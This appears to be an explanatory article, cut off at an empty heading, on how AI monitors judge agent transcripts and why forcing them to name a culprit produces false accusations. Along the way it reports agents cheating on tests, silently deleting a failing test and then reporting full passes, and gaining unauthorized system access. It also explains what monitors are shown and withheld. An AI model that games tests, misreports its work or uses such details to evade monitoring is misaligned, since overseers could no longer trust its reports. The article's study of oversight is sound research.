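# Letting AI monitors abstain instead of forcing them to name a culprit

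## What a monitor is asked, and the forms its answer can take

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads what another AI agent did, said or reasoned and reports whether it misbehaved. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by running commands, editing files and sending messages. Companies use monitors because agents produce far more work than people have time to read, and because agents have sometimes cheated on tests, deleted things they should have left alone and broken into computer systems outside their task.

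Whoever writes a monitor's instructions decides which answers it can give. Some instructions require the monitor to name a culprit, and others require a yes or no, or a number. Some allow it to abstain, meaning to answer that the evidence does not settle the question. The argument for allowing abstention is that a monitor forced to name a culprit will sometimes name an agent that did nothing. It is less clear whether abstention helps in practice, because the monitor may also abstain when it should have raised the alarm.

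### What a monitor reads and what follows a flag

Most monitors work from a transcript, the record of an agent's instructions, messages, commands and results. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a common arrangement inside AI companies, in which a monitor reads transcripts after the agents have acted and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do about it.

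Monitors differ in how much of the transcript they get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that outside firms testing the AI company's unreleased models run a monitor over the model's thinking, actions and network activity. The monitor in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, gets much less. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor, and removes the commands' output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that this has a drawback. When an agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the monitor has to answer yes or no without being able to tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

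In Claude Code, a flag blocks the command before it runs. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for another way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops the agent and calls in a person. This monitor is now the default on four of the product's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic built a stricter monitor in the summer of 2026 for its own cybersecurity tests, in which a single flag blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Monitors that read finished transcripts can't block anything, so their flags go into a reviewer's queue or into a statistic, such as the share of runs in which a model cheated. People may never look at the individual cases behind that statistic.

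A wrong flag can therefore cause anything from a short delay to a false entry in a published figure. It can also do damage if it reaches the agent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about agents that damage correct work after being falsely accused.

### Five agents and a disabled test

Suppose five coding agents, A to E, share the codebase of an online shop. At 14:00 a test that checks the limit on refunds fails, and the release has to wait. At 14:40 a new line appears in the test file, making the test program skip that test. The remaining tests pass and the release goes out. The change came from an account that all five agents use. Ten minutes before the change, agent C, which was working on the refund code, had written that the test was "blocking everything". Agent E had edited the same file that morning. The team's rules allow an agent to switch off a test that fails at random if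 it files a ticket. The monitor gets the log but cannot see the ticket system.

Agents do switch tests off in practice. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a test-repair system in which an agent failed several times to fix one test, silently removed it, and then reported a 100% pass rate on the remaining tests.

A monitor reading the log has two questions to answer. Detection means deciding whether any misconduct took place. An agent may have switched the test off to get the release out, or the test may have been unreliable and the change within the rules. Attribution means deciding which agent, or which step, was responsible. A monitor may be able to answer one question without the other. A message from the shared account admitting that the test was sound would settle detection but leave all five agents under suspicion. If each agent had its own account, the log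 would show who made the change, but without the ticket the monitor still couldn't tell whether the change was misconduct.

A monitor can also get detection right and attribution wrong. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test built on the records of an invented company, ten language models had to pick out the employees who posed a threat. All ten found the two who did, but eight also accused Chris, the victim of a phone scam.

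"Nobody did it" and "I cannot tell" are also different answers, though both leave every agent unaccused. "Nobody did it" is a verdict about what happened. To give it on this log, the monitor would need grounds for thinking the change was legitimate, and a team that receives it will close the case. "I cannot tell" is an abstention, a statement about the evidence, and a sensible team will respond by looking for the ticket.

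A monitor that can give only two answers has to report its doubt as one of them. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) counts how often this happens with monitors that must accept or reject an agent's steps before they run. In one setting, the monitor rejected 29 sound pieces of work. For 14 of them, its stated reason was that it needed to see more or that the evidence was insufficient.

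### The same log in five formats

| Format | Question to the monitor | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the culprit | Which agent is responsible? | "Agent C." |
| Yes or no | Did any agent misbehave? | "Yes." |
| Yes, no or cannot tell | Did any agent misbehave, or does the log leave it open? | "Cannot tell." |
| Score from 0 to 100 | How likely is it that an agent misbehaved? | "60." |
| Verdict or referral | Did any agent misbehave? If the log leaves it open, who should look next? | "Refer to a person who can check the tickets." |

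A monitor that thinks misconduct is somewhat more likely than not, and that C is the most likely culprit by a small margin, could give any of the five answers. A reader who saw only "Agent C" would not know how uncertain the monitor was.

The name and the bare "yes" both come from forced choice, a format that allows only substantive verdicts. Naming is the stricter form because the question "which agent?" assumes there was misconduct. Adding "nobody" to the list of names would remove that assumption, but the monitor still could not answer "I cannot tell".

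A suspicion score lets a monitor express doubt, but someone still has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A case that scores 60 would be flagged with a threshold of 50 but not with a threshold of 80.

Referral means passing an unsettled case to a person or a stronger model, which then has to take it on. A plain "cannot tell" does not ensure this. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a system that distinguishes referral from abstention. Its language model can label an alert malicious, benign, uncertain or in need of further investigation. "Uncertain" is for alerts that allow no conclusion and offer no lead worth following. "Further investigation" sends the alert back for more evidence, in a loop that runs at most twice. In the refund case, the ticket system is such a lead, so a referral is more useful there than an abstention with no follow-up.

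### Error rates and precision

A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of real misconduct it does not flag. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of measures. The base rate is the share of the cases the monitor reads that contain misconduct. If 50 of 1,000 logs contain real misconduct, the base rate is 5%.

| | Real misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
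|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This monitor misses 10 of the 50 real cases, a miss rate of 20%, and flags 95 of the 950 innocent ones, a false alarm rate of 10%. Of its 135 flags, 40 are right. That share, about 30%, is its precision, and anyone who has to act on a flag needs to know it. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*,

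precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Precision falls sharply when misconduct is rare. If only 5 logs in 1,000 contain misconduct, the same monitor raises 4 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so its precision drops to 4% even though its error rates haven't changed.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports results for a small text classifier that looks for agents claiming success on tasks they failed. When it flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, it finds 72% of the false claims, but half of its flags are wrong. These figures imply that only about 7% of the runs contained a false claim, so wrongly flagging about 5% of the others was enough to produce as many false alarms as correct flags.

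Serious misconduct is far rarer than that. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. A first scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed. The search found four incidents across seven runs, and the company already knew about all of them. On the full set of transcripts, a monitor that wrongly flagged one innocent transcript in 100,000 would raise about 4,800 false flags and at most seven true ones.

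An abstention on a guilty case counts as a miss unless a later check catches the case. On an innocent case it never counts as a false alarm, because "cannot tell" is not a flag. A monitor that always abstained would have a false alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%, so a low false alarm rate alone is not an argument for abstention.

### Telling guilty from innocent, or accusing more readily

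Suppose someone rewrites the monitor's instructions, and it now catches 46 of the 50 real cases instead of 40. If its false alarms on innocent cases stay at 95, it has become better at telling guilty from innocent. If they rise to 238, it merely accuses more readily, which explains the six extra catches.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions made on noisy evidence, puts a number on each. Let *H* be the share of real misconduct that the monitor flags (one minus the miss rate), *F* the false alarm rate, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

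*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the monitor separates guilty cases from innocent ones. The criterion, *c*, is its threshold for accusing, so a lower *c* means that it accuses more readily. The original monitor has a *d′* of 2.1 and a *c* of 0.2. With 46 catches and 238 false alarms, *d′* is still 2.1, but *c* falls to −0.4. If the number of catches stays the same and there are 95 false alarms, *d′* rises to 2.7.

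A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compare how well two small models judge when a task calls for a tool. Averaged over the cases that need the tool and those that do not, their accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64. Yet one rarely uses the tool, even where it should, while the other uses it on most examples, including many where it should not.

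The gap can be even wider among models that check other models' work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. They varied how detailed the recommender's account of its own checking was, starting from no account. Together, the reviewers caught more than 99% of the errors with no account and 100% with the most detailed one. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible reviewer went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, a change that the catch rate alone would not have revealed. The two frontier models' results barely changed.

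Lowering the threshold for flagging an attack does not always catch more attacks, either. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searched computer records for attacks and rated their level of suspicion. Counting "medium" suspicion as an attack, as well as "high", produced more false positives for most models and often did not change the share of real attacks found. GPT-5 was an exception on one kind of data.

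A comparison can show a gain in discrimination only if the false alarm rates are roughly equal. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) makes such a comparison for detectors that try to predict when an agent is about to leak a secret. A detector that reads the agent's internal activity catches 82% of the leaks when its threshold is set to flag 5% of harmless calls. A general-purpose monitor that reads only the text catches 26% at a similar flag rate. Most of that advantage comes from training on labelled examples, since a simple word-based classifier with the same training came close.

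A monitor's criterion for accusing an agent also depends on how the question is worded. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options moved language models' criterion by 0.78 on average and their sensitivity by only 0.16, in no consistent direction. In the invented example above, a criterion shift of about 0.6 more than doubled the false alarms. Adding a "cannot tell" option changes the prompt at least as much as reordering the options does. If a monitor then accuses fewer innocent agents, it may just have adopted a stricter criterion, so the miss rate is also needed to judge whether the change is an improvement.

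## Why a monitor that must name someone accuses the innocent

A monitor that has to answer "which agent is responsible?" names an agent in every run it reads, including the runs in which nobody did anything wrong. Two numbers determine how many of its accusations are false. One is the base rate, written *π* here. The other is *a*, the share of runs with a culprit in which the monitor names the right agent. An accusation is correct only if the run has a culprit and the monitor picks that agent, which happens in a share *πa* of all runs. Every run produces exactly one accusation, so

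false share of accusations = 1 − *πa*.

If 5% of runs contain a culprit and the monitor never picks the wrong agent, 95% of its accusations are still false. The formula splits into two parts:

1 − *πa* = (1 − *π*) + *π*(1 − *a*).

The term 1 − *π* is the share of runs with no culprit, where any name is wrong. The term *π*(1 − *a*) is the share with a culprit where the monitor named somebody else. Better naming shrinks only the second term, which is small when misconduct is rare. At a base rate of 5%, raising *a* from 50% to 100% lowers the false share of accusations from 97.5% to 95%. Even with perfect naming, most accusations are false when fewer than half of all runs contain a culprit.

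The same arithmetic applies to a single case. Suppose the monitor reading the refund log puts the chance of misconduct at 60%. It estimates that, if there was misconduct, agent C has a 30% chance of being the culprit, E 25%, and the other three 15% each. C is its best guess, and that answer has an 18% chance of being right.

If the monitor first decides whether anything happened and names an agent only in the runs it flags, the false share of its accusations becomes 1 − *a* × precision. Forced naming is the special case in which the monitor flags every run, so its precision equals the base rate. With perfect naming, the monitor in the earlier table would make 95 false accusations in 1,000 runs instead of 950, though it would miss 10 culprits.

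### How Who&When defines a culprit

Most of the evidence on how well models name culprits comes from failure attribution, the task of finding which of several agents working together caused a run to fail. The failures it studies are mistakes, which may be honest, so it is only indirect evidence about monitors that look for misconduct.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task and built a benchmark for it called Who&When. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take what agent *i* did at step *t*, replace it with the correct action, and let the later steps adjust. Call the altered run *τ*′. The error was decisive if

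*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0,

in other words, if correcting it would have turned failure into success. When a run contains several decisive errors, only the earliest counts, and the agent that made it is the responsible one.

Under this definition, a successful run has no decisive error, so "who did it?" has no right answer. Who&When contains only failed runs, so *π* is 100%. The refund case would not qualify because the release went out, so the run counts as a success.

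The benchmark has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. For each failure, three experts named one agent and one step as responsible. Zhang and colleagues then tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it flags as a mistake. In binary search, it selects one half of the log as containing the mistake, then repeats this on the selected half until one step is left. Binary search always ends in an accusation because the model can't choose "neither half".

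| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Step-by-step | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Binary search | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |

These figures are averages over hand-built and automatically generated systems, and over runs with and without access to the correct answer to the question. The method that was best at finding the responsible agent still named the wrong one in almost half of the cases, even though every case had a culprit, and it did worse than chance at finding the step. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did not do consistently better.

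### The best results of 2026

Part of the difficulty is that the Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded both for 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Their best method searches the log for suspects, then reruns the system from the suspect step to see whether a change would have helped. It named the right agent in 66.7% of cases and the right step in 33.3%. When the method was not given the correct answer to the task, which a monitor often lacks, the figures were 60.6% and 27.6%.

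They also measured how missing evidence affects accuracy. A version of the method without reruns found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. When they withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. They judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases in Who&When (about 39), a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the agents' outputs alone. "I cannot tell" would be a sensible answer in those cases, but the scoring gives credit only for the right name.

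*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads from one step to later ones, and reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares on Who&When, for both kinds of system. Step accuracy is still markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method in the comparison.

### When there is no single culprit

Newer work has largely kept the definition. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still takes a failed run and looks for the earliest step that caused the failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to the benchmark, with 12,326 failed runs. Its makers planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. Because they know which errors they planted, their labels depend less on opinion, but every run in the set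 still has a culprit.

Real failures often have several culprits. In many of the Who&When runs, more than one agent made a mistake, and the experts who labeled the logs had to choose the most serious one. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs in Who&When Pro also have more than one acceptable answer.

Other failures have no guilty agent. A website may lack the information an agent needs, and the experts had to visit the sites to tell this apart from a careless search. An agent can also do everything its role requires and still get the answer wrong. *AUDITA* (2026), a method that checks agents against a register of their duties, treats this as an honest error for which nobody is culpable. In a test on a system that solves school mathematics problems, a language model using the all-at-once method had a responsibility error of 0.589 against that standard, compared with 0.223 for a method that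 divides responsibility among the agents.

The answer also depends on the rule for assigning responsibility. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Who&When would assign responsibility to the first agent because its error came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues would assign it to the checker because the run could still have recovered until the checker failed. A monitor that can name only one agent has to be wrong under one of these rules.

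Experts who read the same log often disagree too. The three who labelled Who&When each marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, and they settled those cases by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the disagreements instead of resolving them. Three experts went through 289 logs separately and flagged as many steps as they liked. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of how to do the task. In one example, one analyst expects an agent to search the web first, while another is content for it to start by writing code.

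They then had models read each log three times and ranked the steps by how often a model flagged them. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the steps that most experts flagged rank near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, scored 0.44 on hand-built systems and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. These results don't fully support In and colleagues' conclusion that models looked bad at attribution mostly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. A ranking can earn partial credit where a single name earns none, so the two kinds of score aren't comparable. A score of 0.44 also leaves plenty of room for error.

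The disagreement is also less hopeless than the 16.2% suggests. Two experts can flag different steps but blame the same agent. When the experts in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* each picked one culprit under a shared rule, their agreement before any discussion was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clear rules about who is responsible for what would also help a monitor. But where experts still disagree, a monitor that gives only a name hides this, and a reader can't tell whether every expert would blame that agent or only one would.

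### More judges and the same wrong name

Using several judges does not necessarily protect innocent agents from blame. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had the agents that carried out a task investigate its failure themselves. Each agent reviews its own part in the run and what it saw of the others, then votes in private, and a tally of the votes picks the culprit. They tested this on Who&When and on their own benchmark, BLAME, which simulates a rehabilitation clinic and a trading firm.

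The trading firm has twelve agents and fifteen components that could be at fault. In each of 102 trials per model, the researchers made one agent misbehave, for instance by having the News Analyst invent a corporate scandal. They compared votes agents cast after writing only their own review with votes cast after reading everyone's.

| Model | Right culprit, own review only (%) | Right culprit, after reading all reviews (%) | Unanimous votes, before and after (%) |
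|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85 | 36 | 0 → 55 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83 | 34 | 0 → 43 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67 | 54 | 4 → 30 |

The cause was a harmless oddity in a data feed, which contained financial results from after the simulated date. Most of the reviews mentioned it. An agent voting alone usually named the most serious problem, which was the planted one. After reading that its peers suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, it often added that analyst to its vote. With GPT-OSS 120B, 82% of the votes kept the real culprit and added an innocent component. So many agents added the same one that it received at least as many votes as the culprit. Letting the agents question each other afterwards recovered some accuracy for the two models that had lost the most, but never brought it back to the level of independent voting.

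In the clinic and on Who&When, sharing the reviews also made votes more unanimous but had no significant effect on accuracy. No innocent component stood out in those logs as the analyst did. Sharing reviews seems to lower accuracy only when the log contains a conspicuous false lead, such as agent C's complaint in the refund log that the test was "blocking everything".

A single model acting as judge made the same mistake when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it the whole log, told it that a fault had occurred, and asked which component was to blame. In the 85 trials where another component was at fault, the three models tested still named the Fundamentals Analyst 42, 68 and 36 times. False accusations therefore concentrate on whichever agent looks odd.

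The study also offers tentative evidence that abstention helps. Agents could cast an empty vote, accusing nobody. When GPT-OSS 20B voted straight from the trading logs, its agents accused 7.6 of the 15 components on average, and the group found the culprit in 37% of trials. After each agent had written its own review, 55% of the votes were empty, about two-thirds of the rest named the culprit and nobody else, and the group's accuracy rose to 67%. Agents with nothing to report had stopped adding noise to the tally. But they could cast empty votes in both conditions, so the gain comes from the review together with the abstentions it prompted. The tally always marked as many components as there were planted faults, so the group could never return "nobody". The researchers plan to test an explicit instruction allowing abstention.

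### A monitor that can return an empty list

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can finish without accusing anyone. For each of 14 types of error, such as skipping a necessary check, a model uses the log to label the claim that some agent made that error as "entail", "neutral" or "contradict". "Neutral" covers mixed, weak or incomplete evidence, so it amounts to abstaining on that claim. The model names agents only for claims it labels "entail" and otherwise returns an empty list. It can also return an empty list when it is confident that an error happened but not about who made it.

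On Who&When, such a monitor accused more innocent agents with all four proprietary models. With GPT-4.1, the share of accusations that named a responsible agent fell from 47.5% to 30.6%, while the share of responsible agents it caught rose from 30.3% to 71.7%. A combined measure of the two rose only from 42.3 to 42.9. The main change was that the monitor accused more agents. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lead to "less conservative predictions".

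A likely reason is that the method gives the model 14 opportunities to accuse someone. The model can name nobody each time, but it must do so all 14 times to clear a faultless run. If it wrongly accepts each claim about such a run with a probability of only 5%, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

The paper's ablations, tests in which researchers remove or change one part of a method, don't show whether permission to name nobody helped or hurt, because none removes only the empty list and the task is again to explain runs that failed. Qiao and colleagues compare their method with versions that look for the agent before the error, that reason step by step, or that replace the claims with a checklist of questions. The checklist version does worse at finding agents on their main benchmark, with a combined score of 31.6 against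 47.9.

### When a forced guess is reasonable

Developers may still want a name, even an uncertain one. When they debug a system, they already know that the run failed, so *π* is close to 100% and the false share is only 1 − *a*. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports 66.7% accuracy, at which two names in three are right. A wrong name wastes a few minutes of the developer's time, but "cannot tell" gives them nothing to try.

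The experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on 184 logs, or roughly 27 minutes per log. If checking a suggested step takes five minutes and a correct suggestion saves 25, the suggestions save time overall when more than one in five is right. Step accuracy rose from 14.2% in 2025, below that threshold, to 33.3% in 2026. Near misses are useful too. On the hand-built systems in Who&When, the all-at-once method rarely hit the exact step but came within five steps of the decisive error in 43% of cases. Across all of those logs, all three methods also agreed with the experts on which agent caused the most failures, so guesses that are individually unreliable can still direct a developer to the weakest part of a system.

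The argument depends on a fault having certainly occurred and on a wrong accusation doing little harm, and neither holds for a monitor that looks for misconduct. The monitor has no evidence outside the log that anyone misbehaved, and its accusation may block an agent's work or end up in a published figure. Counting accusations over many runs doesn't solve the problem either. If most of the runs are innocent, the agent with the most accusations may just be the one that looks oddest, like the Fundamentals Analyst.

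### The missing experiment

A direct test would give one monitor the same runs twice, many of them clean, and change only whether the prompt lets it name nobody. A search found no such experiment. The more permissive prompt is easy to write. *ASCon* (2026), for example, monitors agents live with a prompt that asks whether a fault has occurred at all and lets the model leave the agent blank. The prompt also tells the model not to report a failure just because a task is unfinished or because an agent explored, expressed uncertainty or later corrected itself.

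Suitable runs also exist. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 380 runs and labelled only the 220 that failed, which leaves 160 successes, and Who&When Pro started from successful runs. Someone would have to check the successful runs first, because an agent can succeed by cheating.

A monitor that must name someone will accuse someone innocent in every run without a culprit, so that part of the result is known in advance. The experiment would have to measure how often the same monitor, when allowed to answer "nobody", does so correctly, and how many real culprits it misses once it has that option.

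## Why monitors invent evidence for an accusation

Many monitors have to explain each flag they raise. Claude Code's monitor sends the agent a reason with each refusal, and a person reviewing flagged transcripts is likely to read the monitor's explanation before the transcript. A monitor that accuses an innocent agent still has to give an explanation, which will be wrong in some way.

### How a reason can follow a verdict

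A language model writes its answer roughly a word at a time, and each new word depends on all the text so far, including what the model itself has written. A monitor might be required to write "true" or "false" for whether it found misconduct, and then, if it wrote "true", to add supporting quotations. On the refund log, it might write "true" in 60% of attempts and "false" in the other 40%. Once it has written "true", nothing in the text records the 40% chance of "false". The instructions now require a quotation, so the monitor will most likely quote the most incriminating passage it can find. Nearly every log has a passage that could serve, and in this one it is agent C's complaint that the test was "blocking everything".

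Given a log *x*, the monitor draws a verdict *v* from *p*(*v* | *x*) and then a reason *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*, *v*). A reader wants to know how probable the verdict was, but the reason mostly reflects which passage in the log best fits the verdict. It can sound just as convincing when *p*(*v* | *x*) was 60% as when it was 99%.

Asking for the reason before the verdict avoids this trap, and many current models already reason at length before they answer. But a monitor told to look for misconduct may still start arguing for guilt from its first line, and training that rewards guessing also encourages this. These mechanisms could explain how unsupported reasons arise, but the experiments measure only the verdicts and reasons that monitors give, and none of them traces these steps inside a model.

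### Inventions, over-readings and guesses

Suppose the monitor has named agent C. Its reason could be bad in quite different ways.

| Reason given for naming C | What the log contains | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| "At 14:35, C wrote that it would switch the test off." | No such message | Invented fact |
| "C said the test was 'blocking everything', which shows that it meant to get rid of it." | The complaint, but no plan | Over-read fact |
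| "Nothing identifies the culprit. C is slightly more likely than E." | Weak hints about C and E | Plain guess |

The invented message and the over-read complaint are both confabulated rationales, meaning reasons that the monitor presents as supported by the record when they are not. The plain guess may be wrong about the agent just as often, but it doesn't mislead anyone about the strength of the case.

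A game hosted by Opper, an AI company, produced examples of both plain guesses and invented evidence. The prompt told several language models that someone had secretly replaced one of them with a model designed to destroy humanity, and asked which one. It contained no evidence. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 3 models*, the only options were the three players' names. GPT-5.4 guessed GPT, its own name on the list, and wrote that neither of the other players' arguments added any evidence. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, DeepSeek V3.2 voted for Grok 4.1 on the grounds that an "edgy, unfiltered persona" makes good camouflage, and it counted the other models' agreement as further support. Grok may well have such a persona, but that isn't evidence that anyone replaced it. These are anecdotes from a game, but they show that a model forced to vote doesn't always invent evidence.

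### AutoMonitor-Bench: what happens when a monitor must quote evidence

AutoMonitor-Bench is the most direct test of what a demand for evidence does to a monitor. Yang and colleagues assembled 3,010 cases in 1,505 pairs. Both cases in a pair start from the same request, but in one the AI system misbehaves and in the other it does not. The pairs cover three kinds of misconduct:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases), such as going along with a harmful request or writing insecure code.
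- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases), where a hint in the prompt leads a model to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues kept only cases in which the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- Specification gaming (876 cases), where a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be scored. Two experts had to agree on each label.

The experiment tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open, in two formats. In the direct format, the monitor returns only true or false. In the evidence format, it first returns true or false, then gives a short description and exact quotations for every kind of misbehavior it reports. The monitor can answer "false" in both formats, and the evidence prompt includes an instruction to do so when the evidence is insufficient. There is also only one suspect, so the comparison tests the effect of demanding evidence, not the effect of forcing the monitor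 to name a culprit.

Across the 22 monitors, the evidence format reduced misses on safety and permission violations but sharply raised false alarms. Exact figures are available for four monitors. Each cell gives the percentage in the direct format, then in the evidence format.

| Monitor | Safety: misses | Safety: false alarms | Sycophancy: misses | Sycophancy: false alarms | All cases: misses | All cases: false alarms |
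|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49 → 46 | 29 → 37 | 29 → 11 | 25 → 55 | 36 → 25 | 32 → 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 → 0 | 47 → 69 | 33 → 37 | 21 → 15 | 17 → 13 | 41 → 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 → 1 | 40 → 66 | 24 → 17 | 18 → 36 | 15 → 7 | 36 → 58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 → 4 | 52 → 47 | 49 → 41 | 14 → 11 | 30 → 20 | 39 → 36 |

DeepSeek-V3 had the worst tradeoff. It already caught 99% of the safety violations, so it had almost no room to improve, and its false alarm rate rose by 22 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more misconduct of every kind, but if 5% of cases involved real misconduct, its precision would fall from 11% to 8%.

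The figures for all cases also show both how well a monitor tells guilty from innocent (*d′*) and how readily it accuses (the criterion *c*, where lower means readier). For GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, *d′* fell by about 0.1 each, while *c* fell by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. These three monitors accused more readily without getting better at telling guilty from innocent. Qwen3-14B was an exception, with fewer misses, slightly fewer false alarms and a rise in *d′* from 0.8 to 1.2.

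Yang and colleagues suggest that a demand for evidence encourages over-interpretation when suspicious text is easy to quote. Insecure code usually contains a suspicious line that a monitor can quote, but so does much secure code. Sycophancy tends to spread through a whole chain of reasoning, with no single incriminating sentence. Across the 22 monitors, misses on sycophancy stayed high and false alarms stayed low whichever format they used, although GPT-4o-mini was a clear exception. Specification gaming fell in between. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's misses there fell from 21% to 5%, while its false alarms rose from 55% to 75%.

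It is hard to say how much of this comes from the quotations themselves, because the two prompts differ in other ways. The evidence prompt also asks the monitor to look for "misbehavior-driven features", a broader target than misbehavior, and to assign categories and severities. Yang and colleagues also tested a third prompt, which kept the direct format and added a few labelled examples. GPT-4o-mini's false alarm rate rose from 32% to 48%, nearly as much as when the prompt demanded evidence, while the rates for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-14B fell. Changing a prompt can therefore shift the criterion even without a request for evidence, as reordering the answer options can.

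Yang and colleagues also did not report checking the quotations. Their results show that monitors accused more innocent systems when they had to produce evidence, but not how often the monitors invented that evidence.

Some of the extra flags counted as false alarms may be correct. For part of the safety category, the "benign" case is whichever of two replies to a harmful request human raters preferred, and that reply can still be bad. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found a similar problem when testing model judges that compare answers with source documents. People reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though each had avoided the error planted for it. They found no genuine false alarms: 22 answers contained some other real error, two had the wrong label, and one was unclear.

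### The same demand in code review

Code review offers a cleaner comparison, though it concerns mistakes rather than misconduct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if short programs met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another also asked for an explanation. The fullest prompt asked for the verdict, then an explanation if the answer was no, then corrected code. The models saw the same material each time, and only the required output grew.

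The reviewers rejected far more correct programs when they had to explain and repair. On one set of problems, GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct programs rose from 26% to 73%. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the reason the model gave. In 14% of them the model had invented a requirement, and in 12% it had misread a real one. In 48%, the largest group, it made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail.

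A replication later in the year found a much smaller effect. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, gave the same prompts to six newer models and checked the programs against stronger tests. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of the programs labeled correct when they gave only a verdict and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix. By Farrag's calculation, the averages in the original study were 41.9% and 60.7%. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that had passed the first round of checks, and with corrected labels the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. Some of the reasons that Jin and Chen counted as unfounded were therefore probably true.

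The increase was also smaller in stronger models. Before the labels were corrected, it was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Asking reviewers for reasons still makes them somewhat more likely to find fault, but the early figures don't reliably show how good models behave now.

When the reviewers in Farrag's study rejected a program that had a planted bug, 99.5% of their explanations identified the bug, as judged by other models. A monitor's reasons may likewise be excellent when it names the right culprit, but a person reading a single flag doesn't know whether it has.

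In one of Farrag's side experiments, a coding agent looked for evidence after reaching its verdict. The agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed 300 programs and had permission to run code. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, all of which ended in a rejection. In 168 of those, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and then tested only that version. The agent had checked that its repair worked, which doesn't establish that the original was broken. It accepted none of the buggy programs, but it rejected 18% of the correct ones.

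### A pattern in the white space

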